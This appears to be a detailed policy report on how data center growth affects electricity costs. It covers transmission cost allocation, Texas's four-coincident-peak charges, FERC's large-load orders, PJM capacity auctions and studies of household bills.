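Data centers also pay part of that sum through transmission rates. In the example with the cooperative, UCS's method would count the whole $60 million a year as passed on to customers. But the data center would pay $43 million in transmission charges, so everyone else's costs would rise by about $17 million, a cost shift of less than a third of the $60 million. If the new equipment had cost less than $40 million a year, everyone else would have paid less than before. With direct assignment, the data center would pay the full $60 million plus its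 share of the older network, and the other customers' total would fall from $200 million to $167 million.

Jacobs's classification is also open to dispute. He relied on the limited information that transmission owners gave PJM, as E&E News noted in *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*. His total could be too high, because a project that a utility describes as a data center connection might also replace old equipment or serve other customers later. That objection is weak for transformers on a data center's own property, which Jacobs says are often among the costs. The total could also be too low, since it leaves out regional lines and may miss local work that utilities label as general growth. FERC's finding about PJM's website means that outsiders cannot easily check the total, but the basic claim that utilities usually share these costs among all customers looks sound.

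### Texas and the four peaks

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and largely outside FERC's control. The Public Utility Commission of Texas therefore sets both the transmission rates that utilities pay and the rules for passing them on. Under the commission's four-coincident-peak (4CP) method, ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval of highest demand in each month from June through September. A customer's average demand in those four intervals sets its transmission charge for the following year.

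The whole charge depends on one hour of the year. Suppose transmission costs $70,000 per MW a year. A 500 MW data center that runs normally through all four intervals owes $35 million. If it drops to 100 MW in each interval, it owes $7 million, and if it fails to cut back in one of them, it owes $14 million. Many refineries and factories already shut down as much as they can at these times, according to E&E News' *Texas may overhaul power market to handle data center boom*, and other customers pay the costs they avoid.

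Texas legislators ordered a review of 4CP in Senate Bill 6 of 2025. Reliable cuts in demand at the peak can save everyone money, but according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), the commission's staff found that some large customers lower their bills without reducing the costs they cause by as much. Staff also found that measuring only summer peaks misses winter shortages and that a 15-minute window is probably too narrow.

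The commission proposed a replacement in July 2026, in the *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery*. ERCOT would measure demand in a 30-minute interval in every month of the year, so a customer trying to avoid charges would have to cut back in 12 intervals instead of four. New large loads could not avoid the charges this way, because each would pay on the highest of its contracted peak, its highest demand in the past year and its demand in the 12 intervals. Billing would start when the capacity became available, even if the data center was not yet running, and continue for at least 20 years. The 500 MW data center would owe $35 million at the same rate, whenever it cut back.

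Texas would apply that minimum twice, when ERCOT divides costs among utilities and again when the utilities divide their shares among customer classes. This would close the gap that the cooperative faced in the earlier example. Texas can do this because one commission controls both steps.

The proposal also requires large loads to pay cash for their own connections and bars utilities from putting those costs into shared rates. The cost of wider upgrades stays in shared rates for now, though the commission asked the public whether customers should also pay for upgrades that a study finds they need. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) calls this the big unanswered question. Governor Greg Abbott had told the commission in June to make data centers fully fund the infrastructure that serves them, which the cash rule alone would not do.

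In August the governor's office counted more than 474 gigawatts of requests to connect to the grid, over five times its record peak demand. Data centers made up about 90 percent of that. Many of those projects will probably never be built, so any lines that utilities build for them could become stranded costs.

Texas had not announced a final version of the July proposal by early December. In September it adopted a separate rule on connections, after dropping a nonrefundable fee and giving projects more time to start operating (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The July proposal would have used that fee to reduce the transmission costs that all customers share, so other customers have already lost one of the proposal's smaller protections.

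### FERC's orders on large loads

In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to standardize how large loads connect to the grid. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify their current tariffs or propose changes, as White & Case reported. It chose not to write one national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) compares FERC's approach with an earlier one that worked case by case and limited the risk of lawsuits.

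FERC found in its PJM order that the tariff appeared unjust because it did too little to stop costs shifting from large loads to other transmission customers. The finding is preliminary. It covers new loads of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts and do not share a site with a power plant. FERC told PJM either to defend the tariff or to propose two main protections:

- a searchable public list of the local upgrades that large loads need, with cost estimates
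- a standard agreement that guarantees a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs, backed by a deposit or other security, if a large load uses less than planned or never arrives

The agreement would normally bind the utility that buys transmission for the data center, and FERC declined to require one with the data center itself. In the example, if the data center never opened, the utility would still owe about $43 million for the missing 1,000 MW, and the cooperative would pay $43 million instead of $52 million. Whether the utility could recover its payment from the data center would depend on their contract and the state's rules.

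If the data center did open, the cooperative would still pay its extra $3.3 million. FERC wrote that data centers' suppliers should be "ultimately responsible" for the costs of serving them, but that it did not mean to change how regions currently divide the cost of upgrades. Its proposed agreement protects other customers if a project fails but still leaves them sharing the cost of upgrades if it succeeds. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected to this in July (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

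FERC also wants to reduce the number of upgrades. It told PJM to explain why it should not always consider cheaper technology in its studies, and why it should not design a transmission service for large loads willing to cut their electricity use at busy times.

FERC has been cautious partly because its authority is limited. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other grid operators responded to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for loads that bring their own capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched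 large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

FERC had not made a final ruling by early December. It has said that any changes should apply to future deals and disrupt existing ones as little as possible, so the $4.3 billion of projects that Jacobs counted will probably stay in shared rates whatever it decides.

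## Capacity auctions and wholesale power prices

In Louisiana the utility builds the power plants, and the state commission decides who pays for them. New Jersey and some other states in PJM replaced that system with competition. Independent companies own the plants there and sell power to suppliers at market prices, so no commission divides up the cost of a new plant. A data center in Virginia can therefore raise bills in New Jersey before anyone has built anything to serve it.

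PJM runs two main markets. The energy market pays plants for the electricity they generate. The capacity market is an auction that pays plants in advance to be available in a future year, even if they run little. Most of the argument over data centers in PJM is about the capacity market.

### From a forecast to one price

PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand in a "delivery year," which runs from June to May. Most data center demand enters the forecast through utilities, which tell PJM which large new customers they expect, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM then adds a reserve large enough that it should have to cut customers off only about once in ten years. In the latest auction, the target reserve was 20 percent.

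PJM next sets out how much it will pay for different amounts of capacity. It pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 percent of its target, half the maximum at 101.5 percent and nothing at 106 percent. A small change in the forecast can therefore change the price substantially.

Owners then offer their plants at the lowest payment they would accept. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the grid is under stress, so 100 MW of eight-hour batteries recently counted as 70 MW. It accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when the next one would cost more than it is willing to pay. Every accepted plant receives the same price, even if its owner asked for much less. If PJM paid each plant its own offer instead, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept and ask for that, so customers might save little.

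PJM charges each supplier for capacity according to its customers' demand in the five highest summer hours, and the supplier passes the charge on. The price rose from $28.92 per MW per day in the auction for 2024/25 to $269.92 in the next one. For a household that uses two kilowatts at the peak, that is an increase from about $21 a year to about $197.

### A worked example

Suppose existing customers need 10,000 MW of capacity, including reserves. Plant owners offer 10,000 MW at $50 per MW-day or less, another 500 MW at $100, and a further 500 MW at $300. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume PJM buys exactly what it needs at any price.

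Without data centers, the price is $50 and customers pay $500,000 a day. If the forecast adds 800 MW of data centers, PJM has to accept offers at $300, and it pays that price for all 10,800 MW.

| Case | Price per MW-day | Existing customers pay per day | Data centers pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centers | $50 | $0.50m | nothing |
| 800 MW of data centers arrive | $300 | $3.00m | $0.24m |
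| PJM buys for 800 MW, but they never arrive | $300 | $3.24m | nothing |

The extra plants' offers totaled only $140,000 a day (500 MW at $100 and 300 MW at $300). The data centers pay $240,000, so by the test regulators apply to special contracts, their payments more than cover the cost of serving them. Existing customers still pay $2.5 million a day more, and plants that would have been available for $50 receive $2.5 million a day more. The average-cost calculations used in rate cases would miss nearly all of this increase.

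If the data centers never arrive, PJM can adjust the quantity of capacity in smaller auctions closer to the delivery year, but plants that won in the main auction still receive that auction's price.

### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, a private firm, is the independent market monitor that checks PJM's markets for abuses and design faults. To measure the effect of data centers, it reruns each auction with the same offers but without data center demand in the forecast. It attributes the difference between the actual and rerun totals to data centers.

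Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive in July 2026 that data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions. The table gives the monitor's estimate for each auction. The first two amounts are calculated from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues report.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Attributed to data centers | Share |
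|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn | 38% |

The first three auctions total $23.1 billion. Very little of that money bought extra capacity. In the 2026/27 auction, data centers raised the total cost by 82.1 percent and the amount of capacity by 0.7 percent.

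Most of the effect comes from data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. For 2027/28, unbuilt data centers that might open by then accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, according to Utility Dive's report on the monitor's analysis. Over the first three auctions, forecast growth beyond existing data centers accounted for $21.3 billion.

Some of that growth will be real. Lahvis and colleagues cite PJM's own check of its large-load forecasts for summer 2025. Actual demand was 14 percent above forecast in the Chicago utility's area and 12 percent above in Dominion's, which is mostly in Virginia. In three other utilities' areas, the large loads in the forecast did not appear at all. The forecasts are unreliable for any one area, but they were not all too high.

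The $29.4 billion includes what data centers themselves pay, as the UCS count of transmission projects did, so it does not measure what they have shifted onto households. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) also notes that the auction total is not the cost to customers, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price. Other customers' share must be smaller, but the monitor's totals do not show by how much.

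The estimates also leave out energy costs. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024, according to Utility Dive. Judging by the auction totals, higher capacity costs account for roughly $7 billion of that $23.5 billion increase. Bowring says data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too, but many other things affect energy prices, including the price of gas.

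### What the price cap did

The table understates how much data centers tightened the market, because the last three auctions were held under a price cap and all ended at it. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had complained to FERC that PJM's prices were unreasonable. In a settlement, PJM agreed to keep the price between about $175 and $325 for two auctions, and in April 2026 FERC extended the limits to two more. The exact cap varies a little from year to year.

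The monitor estimates that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the first two of those auctions. For 2028/29, PJM reran the auction without the limits and got a price of $554.72 and a total of $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual total. In the rerun, PJM bought only 77 MW more. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap.

By the monitor's figures, data centers would have raised the 2027/28 total by 283 percent without the cap, instead of 65.5 percent. The falling share in the table therefore mostly reflects the cap and doesn't show that data centers are becoming less of a problem.

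Critics say the cap discourages the investment that would end the shortage. One market observer told Utility Dive that PJM was heading into an "intervention doom loop," in which each intervention makes investors warier and another intervention more necessary. This criticism has some support, since PJM bought more than 6,500 MW less than its target in each of the last two auctions. But an uncapped price would probably not have brought in many new gas plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Brattle that investors would want between $633 and $3,040 to enter the 2028/29 auction, because building costs are temporarily high and the price lasts only a year. Without the cap, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more and still been short of power. This evidence suggests that the cap has been a good deal for customers so far, although it might become a bad one if it lasts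 for years.

### Other causes

A rerun that removes any group of customers will show that the group raised the price. In the example, suppose 300 MW of the data centers are already running and the other 500 MW are planned. Removing either group lowers the price to $100. The daily total falls by $2.21 million without the planned data centers and by $2.19 million without the running ones. Each group accounts for about 80 percent of the increase when it is the one removed. The same would be true of 500 MW of factories, which are no less entitled to power than data centers.

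The monitor answers that data centers are what changed. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 of them, a far larger share than in the country as a whole. The rerun is therefore a good explanation of why prices rose. Whether data centers owe the difference depends on the same dispute about cost causation that recurs in rate cases.

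PJM blames its 2027/28 shortfall on supply-chain problems as well as a surge in data center load. In the following auction, coal capacity on offer fell by 3,541 MW, mainly because owners plan to close plants, while new plants and expansions added only 525 MW. PJM's slow connection process caused some of the delay in adding supply. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years from application to a connection agreement. PJM has since reformed the process, but gas turbines are now scarce, and estimates of the cost of a new gas plant have risen from $1,100–$1,400 per kilowatt to as much as $3,000.

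PJM also held the last two auctions on a compressed schedule, with the latest about 23 months before the delivery year. A gas plant can take five years or more to build. A high price could keep old plants open and perhaps bring in batteries, but it could not bring a new gas plant online in time unless work on the plant had already started.

PJM's modeling is a third cause. For the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it credits plants, giving gas plants less credit partly because many had failed in a severe winter storm in 2022. The monitor calculated that this change alone raised the auction total by 49.1 percent, and PJM (2024) quoted that figure skeptically in its reply. Ratepayer offices from four states and Washington, DC, filing as the Joint Consumer Advocates, complained that prices had set records despite adequate supply, and blamed PJM's rules.

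Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) make the largest claim in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid. They rebuilt PJM's model and concluded that PJM gives existing plants about 4 gigawatts too little credit, because plants run more efficiently in cold air and have prepared better for winter since 2022. They estimate that this cost $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction and $4.9 billion in the next one. PJM answers this kind of criticism by saying there is too little evidence that the winter failures are over. E3, a consultancy PJM hired to review the model, suggested improvements but judged the model generally reasonable.

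These estimates cannot all be added together. For 2025/26, Boswall and colleagues' $6.7 billion and the monitor's $9.3 billion total $16 billion, more than the $14.7 billion cost of the whole auction. The two estimates can both be right because the market was so tight that either fewer data centers or more credit for existing plants would have lowered the price sharply. Better modeling might have saved customers billions without anyone turning away a data center, but it would not have helped for long if demand kept growing as PJM forecasts.

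### A separate auction for data centers

Bowring wants data centers to sign contracts for their own generation. PJM would hold separate auctions for those that cannot and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules prevent companies from keeping the promise they made in the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, because a data center that pays its full capacity charge still raises the price for everyone else.

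In the example, PJM would buy 10,000 MW for existing customers at $50 and a separate 800 MW for data centers at $300. The data centers would pay $240,000 a day, as before, and existing customers would save $2.5 million a day. Plants that were always willing to accept $50 would lose that $2.5 million.

The separation works only if the data centers' supply is new or would not otherwise have been offered. If a data center signed up an existing 400 MW plant whose owner had been accepting $50, PJM would have to replace it in the main auction with plants whose owners require $100, and existing customers' payments would double. The monitor's proposal also does less about data centers already operating. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, summarized the monitor's advice as limiting or removing the effect of uncertain forecasts but leaving the effect of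 existing data centers in place.

PJM has proposed something narrower, a one-time "backstop" purchase. In January 2026, its board began work on it, and the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for commitments of up to 15 years for new plants. PJM filed its plan with FERC on July 31 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Under the plan, PJM would buy up to about 6,800 MW, the shortfall from the 2028/29 auction, and pay each new plant its own offer price for 15 years. PJM would also help data centers and plant owners find each other and sign contracts directly, reducing the amount it had to buy.

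PJM would divide the cost among areas according to their forecast growth in peak demand from 2026 to 2028. Each state would then have to assign its area's share to the new large loads. Without state rules that do this, PJM could spread the cost among all suppliers in the area by peak demand, and households would pay part of it. Boswall and colleagues object that PJM would sign contracts running until 2043 with no data center committed to pay for them, and that in August no state had yet passed the necessary rules. Lahvis and colleagues share some of this concern, and prefer direct contracts between data centers and plants because they leave existing ratepayers with less of the risk.

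At $500 per MW-day, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or nearly $19 billion over 15 years. Someone would still owe most of that money if the data centers were never built, or if they closed early.

FERC had similar concerns about how PJM would allocate the cost and accepted the plan only in part in September, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports. FERC had suspended the plan for five months, and PJM postponed the bidding planned for September 30. *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that PJM filed an amended version on October 29, with bidding to open on March 1, 2027, and winners due on May 10.

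By then the purchase had shrunk. Utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full 6,800 MW in the fall, as it planned, it could have committed customers to 15 years of payments for far more capacity than it now seems to need.

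### The dispute over the December auction

The next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due to open on December 9, 2026. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, 3.6 percent more than in the previous auction. The price must be between $181.91 and $337.83.

PJM had intended to leave new data center demand out of this auction, but dropped that idea after FERC rejected most of its plan to cut off large loads that had not brought new generation (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). In November, ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor estimated that going ahead would add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs tied to data centers. That range is plausible because,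 if PJM buys as much capacity as last time, the difference between the highest and lowest permitted prices comes to about $8 billion.

PJM's board refused on November 25. It argued that a late change would disrupt the market, that only FERC could postpone the auction, and that assigning costs to data centers was generally a job for the states. Two days later the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the matter to FERC. They want PJM to buy capacity for large data centers separately and to keep the same price limits in the delayed auction. PJM points to the price cap as protection, and the advocates answer that the cap does not limit how much capacity PJM buys. PJM also argues that every forecast is uncertain and that the advocates have not shown that this one is unreliable enough to justify a delay.

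The advocates asked for a decision by December 8 because courts and FERC have made it hard to rerun an auction or order refunds once the results are in. FERC instead gave the parties until December 17 to respond, two days after bidding closes. As of December 4, it had not ruled on the requested delay.

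## What has happened to electricity bills so far

Average US electricity prices rose 29 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Until 2024 they roughly kept pace with general inflation. In 2025 household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, and bills became a political issue in much of the country. After adjusting for inflation, prices rose in 27 states from 2019 to 2025 and fell in 23.

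Much of the increase has nothing to do with data centers. Wildfire costs account for about 17 percent of what California's utilities collect, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Customers of Central Maine Power pay about $20 a month for repairs after the storms of early 2024. Gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists growing gas exports, which tie US prices to events abroad, among the main influences on electricity prices for the rest of the decade.

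A household's bill can't show how data centers affected it. Researchers have to estimate what the bill would have been without them, either by comparing places that got more data centers with places that got fewer, or by building a model.

### Growth and prices across the states

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory, makes the broadest comparison. It examines how the average electricity price in each of the 48 contiguous states changed from 2019 to 2024, after inflation. It uses a regression to estimate how strongly each of several factors is associated with the price change when the others are held constant. The factors are growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, large wind and solar farms, state renewable-energy mandates, exposure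 to gas prices, major power outages, the earlier price trend and a separate term for California.

According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the findings, real electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in states where it shrank. Demand growth was one of the most stable and statistically significant factors in price changes. The likely reason is that most recent grid spending replaces and strengthens old equipment, which utilities would have to do anyway, so extra sales spread the cost over more electricity.

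The regression has only 48 observations for eight factors, and it measures growth in electricity use from all sources, not just data centers. Prices could also affect that growth, since customers use less power when it gets expensive. Wiser and colleagues argue that this effect is small over five years because people respond only weakly to electricity prices. That is reasonable, but their argument doesn't account for companies that choose a state because they expect its power to stay cheap.

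A more serious problem is that these studies use the average price across all customers. Suppose a state sells 100 terawatt-hours at an average of 12 cents per kWh, and new data centers buy another 10 at 7 cents. The average falls to about 11.5 cents, although no household pays less. Some of the price drop in states where electricity use grew could have happened this way, because large customers pay lower rates than households.

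That probably isn't the full explanation. Beer and colleagues report that household prices also fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska while commercial and industrial demand grew substantially. The laboratory's update, which extends the data to 2025, found the same national pattern except in PJM, where data centers were one of several causes of higher capacity prices.

### A 1947 highway plan as a test

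Companies may build data centers in states where they expect cheap power, and a simple comparison of states would then make data centers look as if they had lowered prices. It could also make them look as if they had raised prices, if companies prefer utilities that connect customers quickly and those utilities spend more to do so.

Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at the electricity industry's research institute, looked for an instrumental variable, which here means something that steered data centers toward some states for reasons unrelated to power prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which usually run along interstates, and the 1947 planners could not have taken 2020 electricity prices into account.

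The calculation first predicts each state's data center capacity from its planned highway mileage, along with population, economic output, household electricity use, region and year. It then tests whether states with more predicted capacity had higher or lower household electricity prices. The data cover 48 states from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers.

| Method | Change in household prices for 10% more data center capacity |
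|---|---|
| Simple comparison over time within each state | −0.03% |
| Simple comparison of states within a region | −0.01% |
| Highway method, 2015–2024 | −0.35% |
| Highway method, 2019–2024 | −0.17% |
| Highway method, year-to-year changes only | 0.00% |

From the third row, their preferred result, they calculate that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. The estimate specific to those years is half as large and implies a reduction of about 3 percent, or $5 on a monthly bill of $170.

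One weakness is that highways predict data centers only loosely. The first-stage F statistic, which is higher when the prediction is stronger, was 7.9 for the full period, and economists become wary below about 10. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test that remains valid when the prediction is weak. It still rules out a price increase, but the true effect could be a decrease of anywhere from 0.14 to 1.2 percent for each 10 percent of added capacity. For 2019 to 2024 the F statistic was higher, at 21.6.

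A strong prediction wouldn't help if planned highways were linked to electricity prices in some other way. Because the 1947 mileage never changes, the method can't separate its effect from those of other permanent features of a state, such as terrain or access to cheap fuel. To address this, Watten and colleagues compare states only within the same region and adjust for population and output. But that means Virginia, the largest data center state, is compared only with North and South Carolina. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

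If the states with more planned highway already had cheaper electricity in 2015, the method would wrongly attribute that existing difference to data centers. The last row of the table gives some reason to worry about this. When Watten and colleagues looked at changes from one year to the next, which removes any permanent difference between states, the effect was zero, even though highways predicted data centers very well in that version. They think the savings take several years to appear. That is possible because utilities change their rates slowly, but a permanent difference between states would produce the same result. They don't report checking whether states with more planned mileage had lower prices before the data centers arrived, which would help settle the question.

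Still, none of the study's five methods shows that data centers raised household prices between 2015 and 2024. The study is good evidence that data centers had not raised the average American's rates by 2024, and weaker evidence that they had lowered them.

### What the industry's consultants found

The consultancy E3 published two reports on the question in 2026. The industry paid for both, and the sponsor reviewed each before publication. In the report for the Data Center Coalition, Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. Their review relies partly on E3's own earlier work, including the Amazon study, and they acknowledge that many of the studies show correlation rather than cause.

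Their review also includes a study with contrary results, in which Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties that got a data center between 2010 and 2024 with counties that didn't, from three years before it opened to three years after. Where the local utility served few other counties, electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. Household prices rose 3.6 percent and industrial prices 6.6 percent. For larger utilities, the effect was weaker or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because a big utility spreads the cost over many counties.

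Beer and colleagues reasonably advise caution with this result, because the median data center studied was only 10 megawatts (MW) and a county's rapid growth may bring both data centers and higher prices. But the result is consistent with how rate cases set bills. Bills rise when new equipment costs more per megawatt than the old average, which can easily happen when a small utility needs a new substation. The result also doesn't contradict the review's conclusion, since prices can rise without a subsidy.

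The other E3 report, *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), models a hypothetical 100 MW data center on the new rate that the Virginia utility Dominion has created for very large customers. The data center company CloudHQ funded the study. It assumes that the grid has no spare capacity, so the utility would need new plants and lines, and that 60 percent of the power comes from PJM's markets. Over the life of the equipment, in present value, the data center would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve. The $37 million difference would help pay for the existing system.

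That margin would disappear if the costs turned out 5 percent higher. Bertolacini and colleagues also estimated a benefit of $166 million with cheaper sources of power and a loss of $92 million with more expensive ones. So whether other customers benefit depends on what new power plants cost, which has been rising.

Like E3's Amazon study, the calculation covers single sites. It leaves out any increase in the market price that everyone else pays for power. That increase could be large if several thousand megawatts of new demand arrived together.

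### Virginia's projection

Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and they use over 20 percent of the state's electricity. In 2024 the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which investigates policy questions for the state legislature, published the most detailed public study of how data centers affect electricity bills. The consulting firm E3 did the study's analysis of costs and rates.

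Both sides of the argument quote JLARC's report correctly. It found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them under the way Virginia currently divides costs. It also found that growing demand would probably increase the total to be divided, raising costs for other customers.

Virginia's power demand would double within ten years if nothing held the growth back. That would add $14 to $37 to a Dominion household's monthly bill by 2040, according to Axios' *The data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025). The projection assumes that utilities can build what is needed, which is doubtful. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) concluded that meeting all of the demand would be very difficult. It would require building solar farms at twice the 2024 rate, along with more wind power, gas plants and transmission lines. Meeting even half of the demand would take substantial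 construction.

In its analysis for the commission, E3 gave three reasons why bills can go up even when a data center pays its share. The new equipment may be expensive enough to raise the utility's borrowing costs. A rapidly growing class of customers can underpay for a while, because regulators update each class's share of costs only from time to time. Heavy demand in one place raises wholesale prices nearby. E3 also found that fast growth was unlikely to lower rates in the near term unless utilities had built the plants and lines in advance.

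Virginia's electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, fell in the years up to 2024, but Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that they rose in 2025, as did prices in Texas. Virginia legislators have considered changing who pays. The state's utility regulator estimated that one bill would cut a typical Dominion household's $170 monthly charge by $5.54 and raise the largest users' charges by 15 percent, according to the local station Real Radio 804, summarizing a *Richmond Times-Dispatch* story. The bill would change how customers share the cost of plants and lines, but not the total. "Paying the full cost of service" therefore depends on a method of division that legislators can change. Still, saving $5.54 a month would not offset even the low end of JLARC's projection.

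### A model of Texas in 2030

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what would happen in Texas if every announced data center were built. Zhou and Xia, engineers at Oregon State University, worked with a federal energy laboratory. The team counted 371 projects with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, placed each at its reported location and assumed it would run at about 90 percent of full power.

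A computer model then calculated the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and lines to serve them, and the wholesale price of power with and without the data centers. A second model, with an artificial network that resembles the Texas grid, identified which lines would overload and what reinforcing them would cost. The researchers repeated the planning step with the weather of five different years. They simulated only May through October, when Texas demand is highest.

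In the main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, so a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $16.40 more each month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase. The average wholesale price rises from $26 to $38 per megawatt-hour, and all customers' suppliers pay it. The other 32 percent is for reinforcing the transmission network, which would require $32 billion of investment.

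| Case, with 2023 weather unless stated | Increase per kWh | Per month at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Companies can build gas plants beside the data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Data centers pay no share of the new transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |
| Main case, range over the weather of five years | 1.28–2.26 cents | $12.80–$22.60 |

The third row matters for the dispute over Texas's four-peak transmission charges. If every data center avoided those charges completely, this household would pay $2.30 a month more than in the main case. That is worth preventing, but a rule that makes data centers pay for transmission would not reduce the wholesale increase of about $11 a month.

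Where power plants are built makes a bigger difference. If gas plants can be built beside the data centers, the increase in household bills is 44 percent smaller, mostly because wholesale prices rise less. The saving depends on low construction costs. If plants there cost 50 percent more than elsewhere, the modeled system again needs nearly as many transmission lines as before.

Zhou and colleagues say these are modeled results, not forecasts of anyone's bill. Many of the announced projects may never open, and about 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts are already running, so some of the effect should be in today's prices. Cutting the announced load to a quarter lowers the wholesale increase only from 1.12 cents to 0.67. Once a grid needs new plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, and all customers pay the higher price however many plants the grid needs.

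Other assumptions could push the result either way. The model assumes utilities plan with perfect knowledge of the future, and it leaves out winter and any power that data centers generate for themselves. The main case uses a simplified version of Texas's rule for pricing power in a shortage. With a closer imitation of the actual rule, the wholesale part is 0.81 cents for 2023 weather but between 2.34 and 2.89 cents for the other four years. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its size is very uncertain.

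### Why the results differ

The studies look contradictory mainly because they measure different things. The two that found lower prices cover the whole country and end in 2024, while the two that project higher bills cover future years in places where data centers are clustering.

| Study | Period | Price or cost studied | State of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Average over all customers in each state | Enough capacity in most places |
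| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Household average in each state | Enough capacity in most places |
| Bertolacini and colleagues | Life of one new data center | Its payments and the cost of serving it | No spare capacity, but new plants available |
| JLARC | To 2040 | Bills of Dominion households | Very large need for new plants and lines |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2030 | Summer costs of Texas households | New plants and lines needed quickly |

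Spare capacity explains a good part of the difference. Watten and colleagues estimate that an extra kWh cost about 4 cents to generate in the Northeast in the mid-2010s, and that the fixed cost of a new gas plant adds less than 4 cents even at today's inflated prices. Together these are well below the average retail price, which was 12 cents nationally at the time, so by their reasoning growth in demand should lower prices nearly everywhere. But the retail price includes the cost of neighborhood wires, which a data center on the high-voltage grid neither uses nor pays for. The effect on household bills therefore depends on whether the data center's own, much lower rate covers the costs it adds.

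Their reasoning also assumes that new plants can be built as fast as demand grows. Watten and colleagues say this is no longer a safe assumption, because manufacturers of gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are scarce and tariffs have raised the price of solar panels. In a note to their model, they add that a large jump in demand also raises what existing plants earn in states with competitive power markets. PJM's capacity auctions have worked this way. The most prominent reassuring study therefore includes an explanation of why PJM is different.

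Timing matters as much, because the data in both national studies end five months before the first of PJM's very high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. That price added about $176 a year to the bill of a household that uses two kilowatts at the peak, if its supplier passed on the whole amount. In an industry-funded study, Beer and colleagues attribute roughly half of the increase to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, which comes to about $7 a month. PJM's market monitor, one of the industry's sharpest critics, attributes 63 percent of the total cost of the auction that set the price to data centers, or about $10 a month. On either estimate, a household in PJM would have lost more in the first month than the $5 or so that it may have been saving.

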